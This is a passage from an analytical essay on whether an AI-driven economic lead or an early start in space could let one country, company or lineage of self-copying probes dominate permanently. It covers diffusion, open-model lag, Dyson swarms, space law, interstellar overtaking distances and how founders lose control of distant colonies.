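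Members of a bloc might also worry that some of them will later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Bostrom gives a similar reason for thinking that conspirators restrain one another. Davidson finds this less worrying for a single country, whose government can stop half of its own economy from breaking away, or for allies united by an ideology such as democracy.

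### Whether the technology would spread anyway

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection, and he is least certain about it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had developed. If copying stays easier than inventing, followers will add to their 40 per cent.

He expects the leader's own companies to be responsible for much of the technology's spread. An American lead in AI would give the United States an enormous supply of mental labour, which is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials. Most of those are in other countries. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, and their systems would show German workers how to build better robots in existing factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. A single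 AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain, but if several competed, the Germans might keep most of it.

To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made the country richer. Secrecy would also be hard. Davidson points out that just by announcing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, OpenAI made such systems easier to reproduce. Foreign developers can train models on the output of any AI they can rent, and foreign engineers can take apart any robot or chip they can buy. Davidson also doubts that Americans would want to make the whole world poorer, themselves included, to exclude fellow democracies.

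He can imagine two groups that might try. One is a small faction that has seized power and wants to keep it. The other is an alliance led by the United States that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The alliance is more likely because the controls already exist and its members could keep trading with one another.

In comments on the report, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Davidson overestimates diffusion because leaks and imitation happen at human speed. If AI lets the leader make technical progress at 100 times the normal rate, but foreign engineers still need a year to take a new product apart and learn to make it, the leader will have made another century's worth of normal progress by the time they succeed.

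Kokotajlo also expected the leaks to stop. Slater memorised the design of Arkwright's machinery and took it to America, and Fuchs passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. If AI systems in a data centre do all the research, there may be no one like Slater or Fuchs, because no human will have the key knowledge. A foreign power cannot place a human spy among the AI systems, and Kokotajlo thought it would be much easier to stop them from leaking than to stop an industry full of people. He concluded that even a small country with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

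Davidson agreed there would be less spying, but thought spies account for only a small part of diffusion, and that published results and products on sale matter more. He also asked why AI should speed up inventing more than copying, since a copier starts with extra clues. The answer depends on who has the AI. Kokotajlo was imagining human engineers trying to copy the work of superhuman machines, while Davidson was imagining followers with good AI that they had built themselves or rented from the leader.

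They then came closer to agreeing. Davidson estimated that during a very rapid improvement in AI software, a six-month lead might equal having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He accepted that German companies using AI six months out of date might well be too slow to catch up. But software improvement must eventually slow, and the followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new industry took many more years, they would still have time to catch up. Kokotajlo, though, expected the leader to own more than half of the world's useful industry within those first six months.

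He also compared six months at 100 times normal speed to a military lead of 50 years, which he thought enough for a country the size of Israel to defeat the United States. The comparison relies on his 2019 AI Impacts essay, whose original argument he later said contained a big mistake. His point about leaks is stronger, because it rules out the way many earlier secrets escaped. But an AI system is a file, and a thief who copied it would get the whole research staff at once, much as the smugglers of silkworm eggs got an industry.

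Existing companies might hold out for a share of the gains. ASML's engineers keep much of what they know in their heads or on offline machines. Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the next AI company instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson thought the leader would still need many months to match ASML's output.

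### How far behind the followers are in AI

AI offers a current measurement of how quickly followers catch up. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them, while developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open models lagged behind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months.

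The gap is slightly wider than the three months Epoch AI had found for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. It grows to six months if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and because the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a narrower test, in which models reason from photographs of half-assembled furniture.

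In the case Davidson describes, a lag of four to eight months may be weaker evidence for diffusion than it seems. The leading companies were selling their models and publicising their results during those months, which a leader trying to outgrow the world would avoid. The figures also concern software, and a follower that has copied a program must still build factories. Most importantly, the value of a four-month lead depends on how fast the economy is growing. If industry doubles every year, the lead gives the leader 26 per cent more output. If it doubles every month, the leader has 16 times as much output, and if it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times as much.

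### One company against the world

Davidson considers whether a single company could also outgrow everyone else. It would have fewer problems with diffusion than a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that helps a competitor. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research and then buying most of the world's computer chips. Then it would have to build more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

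The world's factories, machines, buildings and other productive capital are worth about $400 trillion. To overtake that in nine months, a company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI reached human level. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

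He later decided that the relevant moment comes after the burst of rapid improvement in AI software, when doubling might be faster. In the comments he sketched a more favourable case with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month. That comes to $16 trillion, still 25 times too little unless the doublings speed up. He still doubted the company would succeed, mainly on these economic grounds, and added that its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

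### Wealth without domination

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson's decision to set military matters aside. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will on either. Before 1945, a state's strength in war depended largely on its population and industry. That is no longer true of a state that can answer any attack with nuclear weapons, so a leader with 99 per cent of world output might still not dominate the remaining 1 per cent. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this.

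Other readers replied that an economy so far ahead would eventually find a way to disable its rivals' missiles, as Gubrud imagined. One added that if most of the leader's industry and many of its people were in space, an attack on its territory would hardly threaten it. Moving that much into space would take much longer than a burst of growth on Earth, but the protection it offers is a reason the contest for space might matter even to a leader that is already rich.

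### Sunlight that nobody has claimed

The Earth receives less than a billionth of the energy the Sun emits. Davidson's second argument is that a country that captured the rest would have a billion times as much energy as the whole planet now receives, as long as it had enough raw material to build the collectors. It could do this without taking anything that others already owned.

Even if each country claimed sunlight and asteroids in proportion to its existing economy, the claims could make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson imagines a United States that has reached 90 per cent of world output through better technology. Other countries will catch up and regain their share once technology stops improving, as it eventually must. But if the United States has taken 90 per cent of the solar system before then, it will still have far more resources after they match its technology. *How to make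 the future better* gives the same reason for treating space governance as urgent, and extends it to a single company.

Davidson does not settle whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system, but the head-start formula gives a rough answer. Suppose every country's space industry doubles at the same rate until the resources run out, as in the earlier example of a shared deposit. If all countries start together, with space industries proportional to their economies, the leader's share stays at 60 per cent. To finish with 90 per cent, the leader must start about 2.6 doubling times before the others. That is 11 weeks if space industry doubles every month, 2 years and 7 months if it doubles every year, and about 13 years if it doubles every five years. A lead of a few months, like the current one in AI, would therefore be enough only if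 machines in space copied themselves very quickly.

A Forethought podcast lists several things that might let the first arrival take more than this: scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes, experience with space robots, and the use of material already in space, which doesn't need to be launched from Earth. But other countries would have strong reasons to object before the leader became powerful enough to dominate them. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, though this would protect their territory but not their share of the Sun's energy.

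### A race to surround the Sun

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. One writer on space governance divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages: the contest for control of the Earth, the race to build a Dyson swarm, and the contest for other stars. He guesses that the first stage will settle about 70 per cent of the outcome and the second nearly all of the rest.

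His case for a large first-mover advantage starts from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who worked out how to take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. Energy from the first collectors powers the mining of material for the next. In their plan, mining takes 31 years, and 99 per cent of the material comes out in the last four. The writer prefers to use asteroids, and expects a complete swarm to take between 20 and 60 years. By his estimate, the area of collectors would grow about 80-fold in the first four years after this loop began. If one company spent $500 million to start it, a rival that noticed four years later would need $40 billion to catch up. That would stop most companies, though it is less than two years of NASA's budget.

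The first builder might hide its purpose for a while by pretending to mine asteroids, since collectors a millimetre thick are almost invisible from Earth when seen edge-on. The writer gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working. Builders could also steal one another's light by placing collectors closer to the Sun, so each would have a reason to keep moving inward until the heat became too hard to remove or the material melted. The best design might then take nearly everything, so claims would not stay proportional even if everybody started together.

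Critics raised different objections to the argument. One thought its timetable was too slow. Mercury weighs over 10²³ kilograms, and a colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month could in theory take it apart in about four years, ignoring waste heat. At that speed a one-year delay would be fatal, so he expected everyone who had the technology to start at once. This is a good reason to doubt that a large gap would open between equally capable rivals, but not that one would open between those who have the technology and those who don't.

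Another critic thought the plan much too optimistic. Small, poorly funded groups do the existing research on mining and manufacturing in space, and he thought they were as far from a self-copying factory among the asteroids as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. A country could narrow the gap with a programme larger than Apollo, but it could hardly keep such a programme secret.

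Davidson wondered whether the second stage would matter at all, since Earth may have enough room for growth to decide the contest first. The arithmetic above implies that this would happen only if growth feeds on itself strongly.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds all the leading space powers, prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. A state therefore cannot legally annex an asteroid or license a company to do so.

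The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell material they extract from asteroids, while disclaiming sovereignty over the asteroids themselves. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Critics reply that a miner who removes an entire asteroid has in effect appropriated it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put such resources under international control, but none of the leading space powers joined it.

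The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, support the miners' position that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also allow countries to announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. Malaysia became the 59th country to sign in October 2025, according to Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2025). China and Russia have not signed and are planning their own lunar base.

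Orbits near the Earth suggest how early users may acquire rights without owning anything. Satellites that stay above one point on the equator must share a single ring with a limited number of slots. Countries register their plans with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Phenomenal World (2026) describes how early users such as Intelsat, a satellite network closely tied to American policy, turned these filings into lasting rights of use. Some filings were for "paper satellites", which existed only as registrations.

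These rules don't limit how much one country or company may take. Putting a swarm of collectors around the Sun would involve no claim to territory, and no one has objected to the several spacecraft that already use solar power in orbit around the Sun. Under the treaty, states are supposed to pay due regard to one another's interests, but no treaty court could compel them to. A party can also leave on a year's notice, and an industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in that year. The law would give the followers grounds to complain and bargain, which may help them while the leader still needs their trade.

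### Who can get there

Access to space is far more concentrated than the world economy. Late in 2025, Behind the Black's *SpaceX launches 29 more Starlink satellites* (2025) counted 161 launches that year by SpaceX, 77 by the whole of China, and 15 each by Russia and the American company Rocket Lab. SpaceX made 60 per cent of the launches by these four. Its lead in cargo is even larger, because its Falcon 9 carries some 17 tonnes and Rocket Lab's small rocket about 300 kilograms. a16z, an investment firm with a stake in the industry, found that only 14 organisations successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025. Six were Chinese, four were American, and four were from elsewhere.

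SpaceX's advantage comes largely from reusing its rockets. At the time of that count, one Falcon 9 first stage had just made its 32nd flight. Zimmerman reported in *Three launches, two by SpaceX and one by China* that another has since reached 32 flights. If claims followed launches, the United States could therefore claim much more of the solar system than its quarter of world output would suggest.

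Launch capacity might not determine for long who has the most industry in space. If the machines copy themselves, launching twice as much equipment as a rival puts a country only one doubling ahead, and the rival can match that by starting one doubling time earlier. Metzger estimates that a lunar industry would need 12 tonnes of equipment, which several countries could send. Launch capacity matters less once space factories can supply themselves instead of relying on deliveries from Earth. New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)* (2023) summarises a similar view from military planning, that the advantage of investing first can be temporary because adversaries adapt.

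A leader could try to keep its lead by stopping rivals from leaving Earth, for example by filling low orbits with debris so that rockets cannot pass safely. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* concludes that even a severe chain of collisions would add almost nothing to the cost of reaching deep space, because a rocket crosses the crowded region quickly. Deliberate attacks on large satellites might close some routes for a time, but would probably not block departure altogether. In *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, the author says he came to think the danger much smaller after investigating it. To keep rivals on the ground, a leader would have to destroy their launch sites, and it would then no longer be winning by growth alone.

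## Probes to other stars and the overtaking problem

A group that has lost the contest for the solar system could still send a probe to another star. The nearest is 4.2 light-years away, and the Milky Way has some 250 billion of them. The first probe to leave may not be the first to arrive, because the trip can take decades or centuries, during which people at home may build a faster one. Whoever arrives first can start turning the local asteroids into machines, and later arrivals will find the system occupied.

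### A probe for every galaxy

The scheme for turning Mercury into solar collectors comes from *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy that a probe from here could still reach. The expansion of the universe has already put more distant galaxies out of reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can do.

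Their replicator, the part that copies itself on arrival, weighs 30 grams. They chose that figure partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree that makes more acorns. The replicator would have to make all its own parts, since nobody could deliver a missing one. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, from Freitas's 1980 design.

Launchers powered by the solar collectors would accelerate the probe, but it would have to carry its own rocket to slow down, and that rocket would make up most of its mass. To brake from half the speed of light, a fission rocket must weigh about a million times as much as the replicator. In the table, c is the speed of light, and the last column shows how long the collectors around the Sun would need to supply the energy for all the launches.

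| Braking rocket | Speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Collecting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Matter and antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

With energy requirements this low, a leader could hardly keep its rivals out by using more energy than they do. A group that owned a thousandth of the collectors could collect enough for the fusion version in 250 days. With 500-tonne replicators, however, the collecting times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years, so the low energy requirement depends on a much lighter replicator that nobody knows how to build.

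Armstrong and Sandberg thought their weakest assumptions were rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 0.99c, a speck of about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. They expected about one probe in 31 to survive the longest trip, so they allowed 40 probes per galaxy. By their formula, if dangerous dust were ten times as dense, only about one in 700 trillion would survive. Trips to nearby stars are much shorter, but a flight of 50 light-years at half the speed of light still takes a century, and no spacecraft has worked for that long.

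### How far a head start lasts

Suppose that a probe leaves at speed v₁ and a faster one follows later at speed v₂. With speeds as fractions of the speed of light, and ignoring the time it takes to speed up and slow down,

overtaking distance in light-years = delay in years ÷ (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 2 years to cover a light-year, while one travelling at 0.9c takes about 1.11 years. The faster probe therefore gains about 0.89 years on every light-year, and if it launches 50 years later, it catches up after about 56 light-years.

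| First probe | Follower, 50 years later | Overtaking distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.9c | 56 light-years |
| 0.9c | 0.99c | 495 light-years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | About 5,500 light-years |
| 0.999c | 0.9999c | About 55,500 light-years |
| Any speed | The same speed | Never |

A leader that sent probes in all directions at half the speed of light would reach about 3,000 stars before the 0.9c follower, assuming the usual density for our part of the galaxy. At 0.99c, it would reach hundreds of millions before the next follower. Even at the speed of light, a follower that left 50 years later would have to travel 4,950 light-years to catch a 0.99c probe. Within our part of the galaxy, a lead is therefore easily lost unless the probes travel close to the speed of light.

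Other galaxies are so far away that the same lead disappears. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years from Earth, and the 0.999c probe would get there more than 22,000 years before the 0.99c one. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that a trip of a billion light-years is worth delaying by a year to go faster by a billionth of the speed of light.

There may be a practical top speed that everybody eventually reaches. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram but increases speed by less than 1 per cent. At such speeds, thin interstellar gas also strikes the probe as a beam of radiation. By Sandberg's figures, at 0.94c it delivers about 150 kilowatts per square metre to the probe's front, roughly 110 times as much as sunlight at the Earth. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) assumes for similar reasons that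 all ambitious civilisations expand at about the same speed. But two independent designs are unlikely to match in speed to nine decimal places, so a head start of a few decades would probably not decide who reaches the most distant galaxies first.

### Waiting for a faster ship

Present spacecraft are so slow that waiting is clearly better. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star at its current speed. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described an "incentive trap", in which people keep putting off the journey because they expect a later ship to overtake any ship they launch now.

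He found that waiting helps only up to a point. If speeds grow by a steady fraction g each year, each extra year of delay shortens the trip by less than the previous one did. The best time to leave is when waiting another year would shorten the trip by only a year, which happens when the trip takes about 1/g years.

Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's example of a destination 6 light-years away, about the distance of Barnard's Star. With growth of 1.4 per cent a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the trip then takes 145 years. These figures fit the rule if the 1.4 per cent refers to available energy. At low speeds, doubling the speed takes four times the energy, so speed grows half as fast as energy. A ship that left a century too early would arrive about 45 years after one that left at the best time, and a ship that left a century too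 late would arrive about 27 years after it.

Speeds cannot keep growing by a steady percentage as they approach the speed of light. René Heller took account of this in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017). According to Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), he found a speed beyond which it no longer pays to wait for better technology. Even the simple rule gives a limit for short trips. If speeds doubled every 15 years, any trip of less than about 22 years would be worth starting at once. That would include the 20-year flight to Alpha Centauri proposed by Breakthrough Starshot, a project for tiny probes pushed by lasers. (Those probes could not stop when they got there, so they would not occupy anything.)

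The calculation also needs a forecast of growth for centuries ahead. Kennedy, quoted by Centauri Dreams, argues that travellers should not delay in the hope of a breakthrough, because growth is the sum of many sectors and a discovery in one is unlikely to change the total much. A self-copying factory might be an exception, since it could speed up most sectors at once.

A competitor has reasons to launch before the best date. Sending a slow probe now does not prevent it from sending a fast one later, and the slow probe will still be first to reach any star inside the overtaking distance. The competitor may also be able to buy, copy or steal the faster design while others pay for the research. A group that expects a singleton to ban private launches has an even stronger reason to hurry, because it may not get another chance.

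A group without rivals could be much more patient. The expansion of the universe puts roughly one galaxy a year out of reach, but a probe travelling at 0.99c instead of 0.5c could reach another four billion. Waiting a million years would lose about a million galaxies, so it would be worthwhile if it produced the faster probe.

### Two groups from the same planet

Sandberg also considered a race between two groups that start from the same place at the same time. Both have mature technology and can turn any kind of matter completely into energy, which nobody knows how to do. Each group makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them. The speed of the probes is then

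v = c√(1 − f²)

Suppose one group has 60 units of matter and the other has 40, and each makes 20 units into probes. The richer group's f is one third, so its probes travel at 0.943c, while the poorer group's f is one half, which gives a speed of 0.866c. At a star 1,000 light-years away, the richer group arrives 94 years earlier. It also arrives first at every other star, so a 60 to 40 advantage at home lets it take all of them.

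The poorer group can do better by sending only a tenth as many probes and using the resources it saves to make them faster. They then travel at 0.9987c and reach their targets about 60 years before the richer group's probes. If the richer group knows which stars these are, it can send faster probes to them too. Sandberg's conclusion that the richer group completely pre-empts the poorer one therefore holds only if neither side can hide its plans. With secrecy, the poorer group might pick targets at random and win some of them.

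Once probes reach the highest practical speed, more resources can't make them faster. The race then depends on chance, and each extra probe improves a group's odds. A group may send large numbers of unreliable probes in case a rival's probe fails on the way, and a richer group can send more of them.

A secret early launch would also help the poorer group. In the 60-to-40 example, a ten-year head start would let it keep everything within about 106 light-years. Sandberg thinks well-informed groups might all wait until technology stops improving, but the richer group would then win, so the poorer group has the most to gain from launching early and in secret.

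### Gathering resources on the way

A group with fewer resources might also overtake its rival by first collecting matter from nearby space. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes at 0.83c to a destination 200 light-years away, and they take 240 years. Its rival can manage only 0.55c and would need about 360 years. But if the rival first spreads through nearby space, collects more matter and then launches at a higher speed, it can get there in 214 years. It has to collect for at least 7 years for this to work, and after 40 years the other group is too far ahead to catch.

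That example is probably too favourable to the poorer group. The model spreads the matter of the stars evenly through space, but a probe travelling at 0.55c would not reach even the nearest star in 7 years. The rival also wins by only 26 years, less than the 40 years or so that Armstrong and Sandberg estimated it would take to put a new system's resources to use. Over longer distances, though, a faster second stage would save far more time than this delay. The richer group can stop for resources too, and Sandberg calls it a major strategic mistake to leave the nearby stars to a rival.

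### Selection for settlers in a hurry

Even after probes reach top speed, a lead can be lost to a rival whose probes spend less time at each star. Suppose two lineages of probes travel in hops of 10 light-years and build new probes at each stop. One stays for 100 years each time and the other for 50. The second gains 5 years per light-year, so it makes up a 100-year head start after 20 light-years. This is true whether both fly at half the speed of light or very close to it, because they differ only in how long they stop.

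In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out where this kind of competition would lead in the very long run. He assumed that settlers differ in what they want, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that the first to land at an "oasis", such as a star, keeps it. Eventually, the settlers at the frontier would be those who could sustain the highest average speed, including stops.

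These settlers would put almost all their resources into launching new probes. On average, only one of the probes launched from each oasis would survive to settle another. If more survived, some settlers could leave a little sooner with fewer probes, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of the rest. Hanson also found that a trillion ordinary probes would be worth no more than a million that could get twice as far before being destroyed.

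By this argument, the first group to launch might lose the frontier to its own more impatient descendants, but only if settlement takes many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that probes can fly straight to distant galaxies and spread to the stars from there, so two or three generations would cover nearly everything. Settlers with other plans could also hurry until the race ended and then carry out those plans. Storing the instructions for this would add almost nothing to a probe's weight.

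In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton could determine the outcome before the first launch by giving every probe the same instructions. If many independent groups launched probes, some would probably choose speed over everything else.

### Civilisations that start billions of years apart

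An early start can be a large advantage on the scale of the universe. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2014) modelled civilisations that appear at random places and send probes in every direction. Each civilisation expands as a sphere until it meets its neighbours.

In his main example, the probes travel at half the speed of light, and about one expanding civilisation now appears every billion years in each cube of unoccupied space with sides 4.6 billion light-years long. A very early civilisation can expect to end up with several hundred times the volume of one that starts today, but the later one still gets about 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

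Speed matters even more than numbers, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. Civilisations that expand a tenth as fast must appear a thousand times as often to fill the same share of space. In another of Olson's examples, civilisations that expand at 0.01c appear 100,000 times as often as those that expand at 0.5c, and the two kinds are only roughly evenly matched.

We can infer little from these results about rivals from the same planet. The earliest civilisations in the model have a head start of about six billion years, and the late ones begin somewhere else, in space that nobody has reached yet. If two groups leave the Earth 50 years apart and expand at the same speed, they fill spheres with the same centre, and the follower's sphere stays inside the leader's. The follower therefore finds every star already occupied. A small lead can matter more between neighbours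 than a much larger one between distant civilisations, provided that the first arrival can hold what it reaches.

### Whether a later arrival could take a settled system

Olson assumes that nobody retakes a settled region, because every expanding civilisation has already reached the highest possible level of technology. Sandberg's reason is that a defender could destroy its resources instead of surrendering them, so an invader would use up many of its own and gain nothing.

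This scorched-earth threat seems credible for machines and perhaps for asteroids, but a star is much harder to destroy. Even using the Sun's entire energy output, a defender would need tens of millions of years to lift all of the Sun's material out of its gravity, so an invader could still hope to take most of it unless the defender had a far quicker method. The threat also might not deter an invader that cares more about removing a rival than about gaining resources, an exception Sandberg allows.

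The defender is better protected by the time it has had to build. On the Mercury timetable, a replicator that arrived 50 years before its rival would have had a full swarm of collectors for almost two decades when the rival appeared. The second probe would have to brake where the defender could see it, then start building from 30 grams. If the second probe arrived only two years after the first, it could land on an unoccupied asteroid and begin copying itself. With machines that double every year, the first arrival would end up with 80 per cent of the system's free material and would have to fight for the rest.

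An attacker that did not need to stop would be much more dangerous. One kilogram travelling at 0.9c carries as much energy as about 28 million tonnes of TNT. A defender 10 light-years away would see the launch only 13 months before impact, or 37 days before at 0.99c. A swarm of collectors spread around a star has no single point to hit, but a large enough attack could ruin much of it. Wrecking a settled system is probably easier than capturing it, so arriving first offers less protection against rivals who only want the system empty than against those who want to use it.

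Nobody can test any of this, and the answer could change with the technology. The first division of the stars could last almost indefinitely if defence is much easier than attack. If attack is easier, settlers would have to keep fighting for what they had, and arriving first would be worth much less.

### What the founder gets

If a colony 100 light-years from home stops obeying its founder, the news takes 100 years to arrive and a fleet sent at 0.99c takes another 101, so the colony has two centuries to prepare. An exchange of messages across the Milky Way can take up to 200,000 years, and the most distant colonies could never get a reply because the expansion of the universe would have carried them out of range.

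A founder could govern at such distances only through instructions sent with the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might place "police probes" throughout most of the reachable universe, with orders to stop anything the group had forbidden. It might do this even if it had no use for the galaxies, since dissidents with a good head start and enough speed could never be caught. Sandberg warns that if the rules are bad when contact is lost, nobody can correct them everywhere.

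The probes would also have to keep following the rules. Digital instructions can be copied and checked very accurately, as argued in the work on lock-in, and a short chain of copies leaves little room for change. Suppose each new generation has a 1 per cent chance of abandoning the founder's aims. After two generations, 98 per cent of the probes still follow those aims. After a thousand generations, enough to cover 10,000 light-years in hops of 10, only about one in 23,000 does. Selection would reduce that share further if the probes that had abandoned the aims spread faster.

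Even perfectly copied probes may not stay loyal to whoever launched them. A machine that can settle an unknown star system must be able to learn and make decisions, so two machines that start with identical instructions may come to interpret them differently. If the settlers are people, their descendants will also form their own views.

In a Nautilus essay, Phil Torres drew on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Descendants who grew apart, with no common government, might have good reason to fear one another. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, rejects this "Hobbesian picture" as largely flawed and expresses more concern that such arguments will delay settlement. Either way, descendants who might go to war with one another would not be a single power under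 their founder's control.

An early launch could therefore secure a great deal for the first probe's lineage, meaning all the machines and people descended from it, but very little for the founder. Similarly, British settlers in North America kept the land after the British government lost it. A distant galaxy would be useless to a founder who wanted wealth or power at home, but one who wanted to spread a way of life, or to stop somebody else from spreading theirs, might succeed without ever hearing about it, as long as the probe's copies kept pursuing that goal.

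Strong defences would widen this split. A colony that could keep out every later arrival could also keep out a fleet from home, so its founder would have the least power over it when it was safest from rivals.
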